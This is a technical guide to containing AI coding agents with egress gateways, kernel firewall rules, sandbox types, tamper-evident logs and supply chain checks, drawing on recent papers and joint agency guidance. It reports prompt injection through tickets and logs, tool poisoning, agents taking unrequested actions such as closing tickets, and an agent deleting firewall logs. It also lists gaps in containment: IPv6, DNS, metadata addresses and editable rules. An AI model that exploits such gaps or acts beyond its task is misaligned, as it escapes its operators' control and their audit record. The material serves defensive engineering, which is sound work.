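# Network containment, tamper-evident logging and supply chain verification for AI agent deployments

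## What the controls protect and what they guard against

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools that run shell commands, edit files and call web services. An ordinary program contacts the services its programmers specified, but an agent composes its commands from its task and whatever text it has read, so nobody can list beforehand everything it will try to reach. Operators therefore place controls in the computers and networks around the agent. Network containment confines the agent to one supervised route to the outside. Tamper-evident logging records the agent's actions so that an auditor can detect later changes to the record, even where nothing prevents them. Supply chain verification checks, before anything runs, that the software, models and tools are the ones the operator approved.

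### A coding agent and its surroundings

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds little besides a copy of the company's source code. Traffic leaving the sandbox (egress) goes to a gateway, which allows or refuses each request and sends a record of it to a log store. The agent installs the open-source libraries that the code needs from the company's own store, a package mirror behind the gateway. Customers and staff report bugs in a ticket system. The agent reads tickets and posts comments through a tool server, a separate program that performs these actions for it. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The language model runs on its own server, and the agent's calls to it also pass through the gateway.

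On a normal day, the agent reads a ticket about a crash, finds the faulty function, installs a newer version of a library from the mirror, runs the tests and posts a comment with the proposed fix. Each step that reaches outside the sandbox uses the sanctioned path, the only route the company intends the agent to use for outside contact. Any contact that avoids it is a bypass.

The controls are meant to protect the company's source code, the customer details in the tickets, the passwords and keys for its services, and its other machines. They are also meant to protect outsiders whose systems the agent could reach over the internet. The log needs protection too, because after an incident it may be the only account of the agent's actions that does not come from the agent.

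### Four sources of trouble

The ticket system accepts text from strangers, so a crash report may also contain a sentence telling the agent to send the source code to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the ticket and the company's instructions as one stream of text and may follow either. Containment limits what a manipulated agent can do. Under default deny, a rule set that blocks every connection not expressly allowed, the agent cannot reach the outside address, but it can still misuse the destinations on the allowlist. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of work on the layer where agents' decisions become actions, Rashidi (2026) advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed, because no known defense catches all of them.

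An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. One benchmark that Rashidi reviews ran 500 scenarios across four agent products and six underlying models, about 7,500 runs, and counted actions that nobody had requested. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the experimenters removed the prompt's explicit statement of what the agent was authorized to do. The company's agent might, for instance, fix the crash and then close several tickets that look related. The gateway stops this only if the company has granted narrow operations, such as reading and commenting on tickets but not closing them. If the agent already has permission to close tickets, the company has to rely on the log to notice the extra step and reverse it.

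The components that an agent depends on, such as a library in the mirror or the tool server, may carry hostile code. In a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers cited by Rashidi, 7.2% had conventional vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, which means malicious instructions in a tool's description of itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, includes a scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent identity performed every action. Supply chain verification guards against compromised components, and the gateway is a second line of defense when an approved component turns out to be flawed.

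The remaining threat is the operator. After an agent has destroyed a customer's data, the company or one of its administrators may want to delete the log entries that record it. The sandbox and gateway can't prevent this, because the person who wants the entries deleted runs both. A tamper-evident log makes the deletion detectable, provided that someone outside the company holds a value to check the log against. In a milder version of the problem, described in another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to nearly everything, so it deletes them. Removing the agent's write access to the logs would prevent this, but an administrator could still delete entries directly.

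### Hashes and signatures

Supply chain checks and tamper-evident logs use the same two pieces of cryptography. One is the cryptographic hash function, which computes a short value of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256) from an input of any length, such as a 40-megabyte library. The same input always yields the same value, changing a single bit yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a value. The company can record the hash of a library when it approves it and compute the hash again before the agent installs it. A match means that the library is the approved one, bit for bit. The check is reliable only if the recorded hash is protected, because an intruder who can replace both the library and the hash can make them match.

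A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer uses this key, which stays secret, to compute a signature over the data (in practice, over their hash), and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these data. It doesn't show that signed software is harmless or that the key's owner signed it, since a thief who has the key can also produce valid signatures. A company that signs its own log can alter an entry and sign the altered version, so its signature alone gives an outsider little reason to trust the record.

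### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging such controls since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the threat as a malicious user who already has legitimate access, so a barrier around the machine would not help. A coding agent that writes and executes code inside a company's sandbox is in much the same position, whether or not malice is involved.

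The study's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorized types of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another program). Each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

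Anderson required any mechanism that implements the idea to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured." Tampering would invalidate the check and any security built on it. Programs that run with the check suspended become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. Without the size limit, nobody could know that the check works in every case. Attack exercises can reveal flaws, but when testers find none, the security of the system is still unknown, according to the study.

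The Honeywell 635, a commercial machine of the period, shows how a system fails. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism does not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

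The same questions apply to the coding agent. A gateway is not always invoked if it inspects web requests while some other type of traffic can leave the sandbox freely. It is not tamper-proof if the agent can write to the directory that holds its rules. If it relies on a second language model for its verdicts, it contains a part that nobody can test exhaustively. The package mirror fetches new libraries from the internet, and if those requests bypass the gateway, then on Anderson's reasoning the mirror is part of the security apparatus and must meet the requirements itself. Similar requirements apply to controls that only record or verify. A log should receive every event, be out of reach of those whose actions it records, and use a format simple enough for an outsider to recheck. A signature check should run before every installation, against a list of trusted keys that the agent cannot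 extend.

Recent designs for agents partly meet the standard. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor on the host computer that handles every input and output event. The monitor is always invoked by design, because the isolation layer around the agent exposes no other channel. A monitor placed where the agent calls its tools, by contrast, covers only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor is tamper-proof and small, so a deployment that uses the design has to ensure that the monitor is both.

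Even a perfect reference monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, including a flawed one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for releasing high-risk actions, makes this point and also assumes that the deployment excludes alternative paths. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers depends on the policy author making no mistakes. The 1972 study assumed reliable user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

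### Why enforcement sits outside the agent

Many defenses for agents are not designed to meet these requirements, because they work inside the agent. Developers write security rules into the prompt or train the model to follow them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that compares agents to operating systems, concludes that a reference monitor cannot be implemented in the prompt. The model receives a prompt rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, and that text can override the rule however carefully it is worded. The study supports this conclusion with experiments on command-line coding agents. It adds that moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because the check must also cover every path.

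*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) builds a general case on the same observation. An agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the constraints on itself. The paper proposes pairing each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts every request, message to another agent and outside call, and then allows it, redacts it, denies it or asks the user. The rules come from a control plane that the agent cannot reach. In the running example, the gateway does the sidecar's job.

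This proposal descends partly from work on managing office networks. *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) let managers define a single policy for a whole network, which a central controller enforced through extremely simple switches. By then, the network had supported more than 300 computers over four months. Tran and colleagues conclude from it that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point, which is the same requirement as Anderson's "always invoked".

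A second root is the end-to-end argument, which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published in 1984. Tran and colleagues read it as claiming that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. For control over an agent's egress, the relevant endpoint is the agent, which cannot do the job completely, so the argument supports putting that control in the network. It can look like an objection because it is popularly summarized more broadly, as keeping the network dumb and putting functions in the endpoints.

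That reasoning holds for where data may go but is weaker on what data may go there, as Tran and colleagues concede. Connection rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved endpoint, "but not from oversharing with an approved one." The coding agent may paste a customer's home address from one ticket into a comment on another that outside contractors can read, and the gateway would treat this as a permitted operation on a permitted server. Whether the disclosure is appropriate depends on who is telling what to whom and why; medical details that suit a health application are out of place at a restaurant-booking service. The proposal therefore combines fixed rules with a semantic check that considers context. This brings back some of the original difficulty, because part of the context comes from the agent, and an attacker who controls the agent may obtain an approval that the check should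 have refused. The architecture also can't control data once they have left the enterprise. The paper reports no trial of its reference design, so its case rests on the argument and on the networking precedents. The argument against self-enforcement seems sound as far as that support goes, but it leaves open how much of the remaining judgment a machine outside the agent can supply.

### What the six agencies ask for

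Government advice has moved in the same direction. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

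The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to segment their networks so that a failing agent can damage only its own segment, and to keep high-risk agents in separate domains. They describe what can happen without segmentation, using the example of a customer-support agent. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked once at start-up. Because the environment has few internal barriers, the attacker then moves on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

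The agencies' requests on logging are more detailed. Agents should run in enclaves "with no write access to logs." A request to delete logs or audit records should wait in quarantine until a human has reviewed and approved it. Operators should record tool use in human-readable form, keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents, and have several independent monitoring systems compare the agents' own reports with the system logs. The agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce very large and repetitive logs, and that tools may act outside the boundary the operator monitors. The logging measures guard chiefly against the agent and the people who give it instructions. An administrator with direct access to the log store could still rewrite the logs without violating the ban on agents' write access.

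For third-party components, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends using a trusted registry, checking that each component is up to date and comes from a trusted source before including it, and keeping an allowlist of tools and their versions. It also recommends that buyers consult the US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. The agencies also ask that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. The document gives no measurements of how much any of these recommendations reduces risk.

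### How much research there is

Researchers have given the network boundary and the audit record little attention compared with other controls. Rashidi assigned each of 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 to one of 17 categories. Access control and tests of whether agents can break out of their confinement have six papers each, and isolation architectures have five. Network egress control has only one, as does execution provenance and auditability.

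Those two papers also fit the software company's needs less closely than their labels suggest. The egress paper's method filters what agents write to each other and how much detail they disclose, rather than closing off network routes. The auditability paper's method builds a baseline of normal behavior from past runs and flags departures from it, which would not reveal that an administrator had rewritten the history.

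The count probably understates how much research exists. Rashidi describes the search as iterative rather than exhaustive and says that a category with a single paper may reflect either a young subject or an incomplete search. The listed search terms include "sandbox," "access control" and "Model Context Protocol" but none for egress, logging or supply chains. The survey also covers only language-model agents, and engineers were filtering network traffic, signing software and protecting logs long before such agents existed. For most of these controls, then, the evidence comes from older systems, and few of the surveyed papers have tested whether it applies to a program that improvises its own commands.

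## Closing every network route except one

To meet Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked, the operator has to close every route out of the sandbox except the one to the gateway. Ordinary networking tools can do this at several points between the agent's process and the internet.

### The path of a packet

Suppose the coding agent runs a script that tries to connect to an outside server. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can send packets, and it sends them through the network interfaces available to the process. Linux lets an operator give a group of processes its own interfaces, routes and firewall rules by putting them in a network namespace. If the agent's namespace has only the loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, the connection fails immediately. A sandbox that has to reach a gateway also needs a link out of its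 namespace, usually a virtual cable to the host, the computer running the sandbox.

Packets on that cable arrive at the host's firewall. If the gateway runs on the host, packets addressed to the gateway stop at the host, but packets addressed anywhere else reach their destination only if the host forwards them. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which proposes an environment for overseeing coding agents, relies on this difference. For agents in a virtual machine, the host accepts address requests, diagnostic messages and connections to its proxy's port, and drops all traffic that would need forwarding.

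A company with many sandboxes usually spreads them over a cluster of hosts. Kubernetes, a widely used system for this, groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod share one network namespace. A network policy selects pods by their labels and lists what they may contact. A networking plugin on each host translates that list into packet rules, so the policy applies wherever Kubernetes places the pod. The policy has no effect on a pod that lacks the label, or on any pod if the plugin does not support network policies. Kubernetes gives no error in either case.

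The next control after the host rules is the routing table of the hosts' subnet, a section of the company's cloud network. If this table has no route to the internet and only the gateway's subnet has one, a packet that gets past a faulty host rule still cannot leave the company's network. However, subnet routing treats all pods on a host alike and cannot block traffic between two sandboxes on the same host, because that traffic never reaches it. Host rules and cluster policies can distinguish between pods and filter this traffic, but they are easier to get wrong, so it makes sense to use them alongside subnet routing.

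### Proxy settings and kernel rules

Setting an environment variable such as HTTPS_PROXY in the sandbox helps programs find the gateway but doesn't block other routes. Package managers and most web libraries read the variable and send their web traffic to the address it contains, so they need no further configuration. But a program can ignore the variable, and the agent can delete it with one command. Even an agent with no ill intent may write a script with a library that never reads the variable, and the script will connect directly if a direct route exists.

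A kernel rule outside the agent's control applies to every program, whatever its settings. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rule with a proxy in Boundary-Bench, a tool for testing coding agents under corporate security restrictions. The proxy handles all permitted egress, and a firewall rule for the agent's user account rejects any traffic that avoids the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. If a script ignores the proxy setting, its connection is refused.

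*InferD* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to a honeypot, a decoy server that imitates AI services and records what attackers ask it to do. These requests can contain web addresses, so a bug that made the decoy fetch one would let attackers relay attacks through it. To prevent this even if the decoy's code has bugs, the kernel drops every new outbound connection from the decoy's user account except those to the machine itself. The design also accounts for container software, which writes its own rules into the host's firewall. Higher-level firewall tools do not intercept traffic that those rules have already allowed, so containers may still be able to make outbound connections that the firewall's settings appear to block.

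General-purpose agents often lack such enforcement. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-source agents that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering. IronClaw had an allowlist, but it covered only the tools run in IronClaw's own sandbox, not those on MCP servers. Only NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a container with a separate gateway, filtered traffic for the whole agent. Pirch and colleagues want one set of egress controls for web browsing, messaging, email and shell commands, because restricting one channel achieves little while another stays open.

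### What default deny has to cover

Linux's older firewall tools keep separate rules for the two versions of the Internet Protocol, IPv4 and IPv6. Even a complete set of IPv4 rules does not block IPv6 connections, so operators can deny IPv4 traffic by default and forget to do the same for IPv6. *InferD* installs its rule once for each version.

The rules also have to cover every transport protocol. Web traffic traditionally uses TCP, but the newest version of the web protocol runs over UDP, and diagnostic messages such as pings use ICMP. A program with a raw socket can also build packets of its own design. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. The service removes raw sockets from the pods whose traffic it restricts.

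Name resolution needs its own rule. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to get the server's numerical address from the domain name system (DNS). This lookup sends a message outside the sandbox, because the resolver passes the requested name to the server responsible for that domain. The sandbox should therefore use only a resolver that the operator controls and that answers only for approved names. If the gateway looks up outside names itself, the sandbox may need no DNS at all.

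Cloud machines can also query a local metadata address for information about themselves, which may include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. A list of forbidden websites would probably omit this address, yet a manipulated agent could do more harm with it than with most websites. Boundary-Bench always denies the address, along with all private address ranges. Sandman's egress rules block it too, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops pods without those rules from reaching it.

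Private address ranges matter because they include other sandboxes, databases and internal websites. Traffic from these systems into the sandbox should also be denied by default. A pod has to receive commands, so Sandman's egress rules let it reply on connections that others have opened, and anyone who can open a connection can take data out in the replies. In an earlier deployment, an unrelated pod could run commands in sandboxes with closed egress until Sandman began requiring a secret token and accepting connections only from the training job and the host.

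Management interfaces are easy to overlook for the same reason as the metadata address. A client with sufficient rights can create pods and change network policies through the Kubernetes API server. Sandbox providers control their sandboxes through their own ports. Boundary-Bench blocks these ports even at its intermediate level, where the rest of the network stays open.

Most rule sets make an exception for loopback traffic because programs inside the sandbox need it. The exception is harmless only if no service reachable on that interface, other than the gateway, will forward traffic elsewhere.

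### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the network rules can remove them. The Linux kernel divides the authority of root, the administrator account, into several dozen capabilities, and changing network rules requires the network-administration capability. Sandman runs the agent's code as root in its container but without this capability, so the agent cannot change the rules. Two setup containers that have the capability install the rules before the agent's code runs.

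Boundary-Bench runs the agent under an ordinary user account, removes all capabilities, locks the root password and sets a kernel flag that stops any program from gaining privileges. Its network control depends on these measures because the firewall rule applies to only one account, and an agent that switched to another would no longer be subject to it.

The agent might also change the rules indirectly. With credentials for the Kubernetes API server, it could edit the policy or start a pod without the label that the policy applies to. Sandman's pods carry no such credentials, and even the service that creates the pods has no permission to create network policies. In the running example, the software company's agent edits source code. If it can write to the repository that holds the network rules, and an automatic process deploys changes from there, the agent can change its own allowlist.

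### When the gateway is down

If the only open route leads to the gateway, the agent loses all network access when the gateway stops working, which is called failing closed. A system that fails open lets traffic through when the check is unavailable. This can happen if a client program tries a direct connection when the proxy does not answer, or if an engineer lifts the rules during an outage to keep the agents working. A kernel rule blocks the client program's direct connection, but company procedures have to cover whether engineers may lift the rules.

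The rules can also be missing. Kubernetes starts a pod's main container only after its setup containers have finished successfully, so a Sandman pod whose rules fail to install never runs the agent's code. Boundary-Bench throws away any sandbox where it cannot establish a restriction and builds a new one. *InferD* makes its rules persist because a host that rebooted without them would reopen every route.

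Rules of the *InferD* type block only new connections. An operator who removes a destination from the allowlist also has to close any open connections to it, or the agent can keep using them.

If a gateway fails closed, a single fault halts every agent behind it. A company that depends on its agents will therefore want several copies of the gateway, all under the same policy. Without them, the company will be under strong pressure to lift the rules during an outage.

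### What each type of sandbox shares with the host

A firewall rule in the host's kernel is reliable only while the kernel is uncompromised. Ordinary containers share that kernel with the host and each other, and send it system calls directly. These are the requests programs make to use files, memory and the network. One kernel flaw can be enough for code to escape its container, and the code could then rewrite the network rules. Yan and colleagues use ordinary containers and state that they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbor on the same host.

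gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles the container's system calls itself and needs only a narrower set from the host's kernel. A microVM, a small virtual machine, gives the sandbox a complete guest kernel of its own on simulated hardware. Kata Containers runs each pod in such a machine, and Firecracker is a program that creates minimal ones. Code that wants to leave a microVM has to get past the guest's kernel and then find a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware.

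| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | Reported drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | One kernel flaw can expose every container on the host |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a second kernel that handles system calls | Slower system calls; some Linux software misbehaves |
| MicroVM (Kata Containers, Firecracker) | The hardware and the software that simulates a machine | A kernel to boot for each sandbox; cloud hosts must support virtualization |

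The choice of sandbox also affects the network rules. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses inside its pods, so moving to gVisor for stronger isolation could weaken those rules. A microVM can make network routes easier to close. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each job in a Firecracker microVM and uses vsock, a direct channel between host and guest, to give the guest only the connections the host chooses. If a guest has vsock and no network card, there is no IP traffic to filter.

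Recent overhead figures are incomplete. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that confines processes without containers, aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, on the grounds that containers and microVMs add too much overhead for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Either startup time is negligible for a half-hour coding session.

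Yan and colleagues timed how long several sandbox managers took to create one sandbox. The median was 1.45 seconds for agent-sandbox, 2.18 seconds for Sandman and 2.46 seconds for OpenSandbox, all of which used pods. Cube, which uses virtual machines, took 0.08 seconds, although 123 of its 603 first commands needed a retry before they worked. This shows that virtual machines can start quickly, but it isn't a fair comparison of the types of isolation, because Cube ran on different hosts with a smaller sandbox. Adding both egress and incoming network rules raised Sandman's median from 2.18 to 3.71 seconds.

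It is less clear how much gVisor or a microVM slows the agent's work once it is running. Yan and colleagues did not measure gVisor, and *Sandlock* mentions overhead for build tools without giving a figure. The slowdown probably depends on the task, since compiling a large project makes far more system calls than waiting for a model's reply.

Restrictions also affect whether agents succeed. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy that combined a network allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

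Removing root access probably lowered success rates more than the network rules did. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without root access, and then only to 53.9% under the full policy. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0% without root and recovered slightly, to 74.9%, under the full policy, though its costs kept rising. The network policy alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible, which required a file from a site outside the allowlist. In another task, which needed a statistics package, the agents' requests to the usual sources failed in 31 of 36 trials, and they tried one mirror after another until they found the package on an approved server. A company can avoid much of this by stocking its package mirror with what its agents need.

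### A layered design for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines many of these controls in a reference architecture for agents that maintain Kubernetes clusters. Its threat model is an attacker with full control of the agent, so no safeguard can depend on the model behaving correctly. The architecture has seven technical layers: identity, authorization, isolation of running code, network policy, checks on tool calls, protection of secrets, and detection. Human approval and spending limits apply across all of them.

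The agent, its tools and the code it generates run in separate parts of the cluster. Generated code runs in a fresh sandbox for each session, under gVisor or Kata Containers. The sandbox has no Kubernetes credentials, root user or Linux capabilities, and its file system is read-only apart from a small workspace. It normally has no outbound network access. If a task requires internet access, a person must approve it and the traffic must go through an inspecting proxy.

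The agent starts with all traffic denied by default in both directions. Its egress policy then allows connections only to the cluster's DNS service, the gateway, and a single named model endpoint. The agent has no route to the Kubernetes API server, so to restart a service, for instance, it has to call a tool through the gateway. A tool server with its own credentials then passes the change to the API server.

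In the paper's example of overlapping layers, an attack has to get past three separate mechanisms. An attacker plants an instruction in a log for any agent reading it to free up capacity by scaling a shop's checkout service down to zero copies. A separate reader agent processes the log and gives the main agent only a quoted summary. If the main agent still attempts the change, the gateway's policy blocks it. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the API server applies its own rule against scaling to zero. That rule would also stop an agent that had stolen a credential and found a direct route to the server.

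The published policy, though, is slightly too open to meet the definition of a single sanctioned path. The agent contacts the model endpoint directly, and routing model calls through the gateway is optional, so the gateway's records may not include them. The DNS rule also allows lookups of any name. An operator who wants only one route could put the model behind the gateway, as in the running example, and restrict lookups to the few internal names the agent needs.

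The services that agents need often change their IP addresses, so the network policy has to refer to them by domain name. The major cloud providers support domain-name rules to different degrees. Microsoft's Kubernetes service offers them as a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google's includes them but handles at most 50 IP addresses per domain name. Amazon's own network plugin does not support them, so operators there have to use the open-source plugin Cilium or force all outbound traffic through a proxy.

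Podala Narasimha reports no attack tests and no measurements of delay or cost. A matrix in the paper assigns at least two layers to every threat, but the assignments are the author's own judgment. The paper also warns that so many policies in so many tools can become inconsistent, and it suggests testing the central claim by switching off the upper layers one by one to see whether the next one down stops the harmful action alone. Until someone does this, the architecture is best read as a careful list of what to build, and the independence of its layers is still an assumption.

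### Beam's enforcement component

Reflection, which develops open-weight models, faced the same problem at much larger scale. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning run for the Beam model generated over 100 million task attempts in about four weeks, and the company's sandboxes ran on more than 20 clusters in two clouds. The agents needed network access to install software and use services, but unrestricted access could have let them cheat on their tasks or harm outside systems through their behavior or the volume of their requests.

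Reflection at first isolated all its sandboxes with gVisor. As the tasks became more complex, some ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs, so the company moved those to Kata Containers. If the network rules had depended on gVisor, Reflection would have needed a second set for the new sandboxes and a way to keep the two consistent.

Instead, each sandbox has its own enforcement component, which works the same way for both types. The component receives every packet from the sandbox and processes it with gVisor's network code, which Reflection uses here as a software library, separately from gVisor's isolation. It checks the destination, the protocol, the preceding DNS lookup and, where necessary, the identity of the server in an encrypted connection. If the policy permits the traffic, the component sends it on as new traffic of its own. Unlike with an ordinary firewall, the agent's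 own packets go no further than the component even when the policy allows the request. Any kind of traffic the component does not handle should therefore have no way out, as long as the sandbox has no other network connection.

Permitted traffic then travels through a tunnel to an egress service that all sandboxes in the cluster share. The tunnel carries the identity of the sandbox and its policy, so the service can log which sandbox made each request. The service also caches frequently requested files, and the policy can redirect package downloads to internal mirrors or to a fixed snapshot of a package registry. A coding agent can then use an ordinary install command even though it cannot reach the public registry.

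Reflection also removed some of the need for a network. Some tasks run several containers inside one sandbox, which would normally download them from a registry. Instead, the host supplies their contents as read-only storage, so the sandbox needs neither a network route nor a password to get them.

This design has more parts that must work correctly than rules inside the pod do. The component has to interpret hostile packets, and a flaw in the shared egress service could affect every sandbox in a cluster. The description includes no figures for the delay the component adds and doesn't cover what happens to traffic when the component crashes. However, the design lets Reflection change the type of sandbox without rewriting the network policy. Reflection's switch from gVisor to Kata Containers suggests that other operators will also want to change sandbox types.

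### Testing that the routes are closed

A policy file records what the operator intended, but the network may behave differently. When Yan and colleagues tested connections from inside, all six pods labeled "egress-denied" could reach the internet. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rules.

Boundary-Bench tests every sandbox before the agent starts, and the agent does not start if a required test fails. One group of tests checks that each restriction blocks what it should. A second group tries variations on the blocked operations, such as using other ports, numerical addresses and programs started by other programs. A third group checks that permitted operations still succeed, since a sandbox with a broken network would pass all the other tests.

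Tests at startup cannot catch a rule that disappears later, after an upgrade or a hurried change. To catch this, the operator can keep a permanent test sandbox with the same template and labels as the agents' sandboxes, and run the tests there every few minutes and after every network change. The tests should try to connect to a host that the operator owns, outside the company's network and not on the allowlist. The host listens on IPv4 and IPv6 and records whatever arrives. Each connection carries only a random test number, so it does no harm if it gets through.

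The test host's record of what it received is important, because a failed connection inside the sandbox does not prove that nothing left it. A firewall may block only the reply, so that the test program reports a timeout even though its message arrived. A test from a machine with open internet access shows that the host is working, since a crashed host would look the same as a closed network.

| Test | Expected result for the sender | Expected record elsewhere |
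|---|---|---|
| Approved request through the gateway | Success | Gateway logs an approval |
| Request to the test host through the gateway | Refusal | Gateway logs a refusal; test host receives nothing |
| Direct TCP and UDP messages to the test host, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Refusal or timeout | Test host receives nothing |
| Lookup of a new random name in a domain the operator owns | No address | The domain's name server receives no query |
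| Connection to the cloud metadata address | Refusal or timeout | None |
| Connections to a neighboring test pod and to the Kubernetes API server | Refusal or timeout | Test pod receives nothing |
| Requests to the test host with the gateway switched off, direct and through the proxy setting | Refusal or timeout | Test host receives nothing |
| Connection to the test host from a machine with open internet access | Success | Test host logs the test number |

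Operators should run the test with the gateway switched off in a copy of the production network or during a maintenance window, because it halts any running agent. If a connection that should be blocked succeeds in any of the tests, no new agents should start until someone has found the cause.

Like Anderson's attack exercises, these tests cannot rule out an open route, because they cover only the protocols and addresses the operator thought of. A short rule set that denies everything by default reduces the problem, because a reviewer has to examine only the exceptions.

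## Deciding which requests may pass

With every other route closed, the gateway has to filter requests. It can apply rules only to the parts of a request that it can read, and encryption hides most of a web request unless the operator arranges to decrypt it.

### One request, read at four levels

Suppose the coding agent traces a crash to an open-source library and is about to report the bug to the library's maintainers on GitHub, a site that hosts code. The company has approved such reports. The agent's program first gets the address of api.github.com from the resolver and opens a connection to it. The program then starts TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, by sending a ClientHello message. This message contains the server's name in readable form so that a machine hosting several sites can select the right one. Once the connection is encrypted, the program sends the request itself,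 which consists of a method (POST, which submits data), a path that identifies the library's list of issues, an access token, and a body containing the bug report.

A filter can work at any of these stages.

| Level | What the filter can read | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | A numerical address and a port | Someone has to update the list when addresses change | Which site at that address the program wants; all content |
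| DNS name | api.github.com, before the connection | Every sandbox depends on the controlled resolver | What the program does with the address afterwards; all content |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | api.github.com, as the program states it | The gateway has to parse the start of each connection | Names that are encrypted or differ from the real destination; all content |
| Full request after interception | Method, path, token and body | The operator runs a certificate authority, some programs fail, and the gateway handles secrets in readable form | Whether the content is appropriate for the recipient |

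### Filtering by domain name

Operators prefer to write rules with names, but the kernel's packet rules match addresses. Cilium, the open-source networking plugin mentioned earlier, translates between the two by watching DNS lookups. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, the operator needs one rule that lists the names a pod may connect to and another that sends the pod's lookups through a DNS proxy on the host. A connection then goes through these steps:

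1. The agent's program asks for the address of api.github.com, and the proxy checks the name against the list of permitted lookups. It refuses a name that is not on the list.
2. For a permitted name, the proxy passes the question to the resolver and reads the addresses in the answer.
3. Cilium adds those addresses to the packet rules for the pod.
4. The program connects, and the kernel lets the packets through because their destination is now on the list.
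5. Every DNS record has a time to live, the period for which a program may reuse the answer. When it runs out, Cilium withdraws the permission, except for connections that are still open.

In Cilium's tutorial *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a pod that may contact only api.github.com tries to reach support.github.com and gets no reply within the test's five-second limit. The operator could instead allow every name matching `*.github.com`, which saves work but also allows subdomains that nobody at the company has reviewed.

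The sample policy in Cilium's documentation restricts connections but allows DNS lookups of any name. For an agent, the permitted lookups should match the permitted connections, to close the DNS channel described earlier.

Name filtering can also block legitimate traffic. Programs often try several variants of a name, and some C libraries, including the one in Alpine Linux images, stop searching when a resolver refuses one variant. The program then reports a connection error even for an approved name. Cilium lets operators replace the refusal with a "no such name" answer, so these programs try the next variant. A program can also lose access if it caches an address for longer than its time to live. The default limit of 50 cached addresses per name could cause problems with a very large service, although Cilium doesn't drop an address while a connection is using it.

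### Shared addresses and encrypted names

The lookup and the connection are separate events, and the permission from the lookup applies to an address. Large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so approving one site can also permit many others. Blocklists have the opposite problem. Campling, Vixie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* that a network that blocks a shared address also cuts off the innocent services there.

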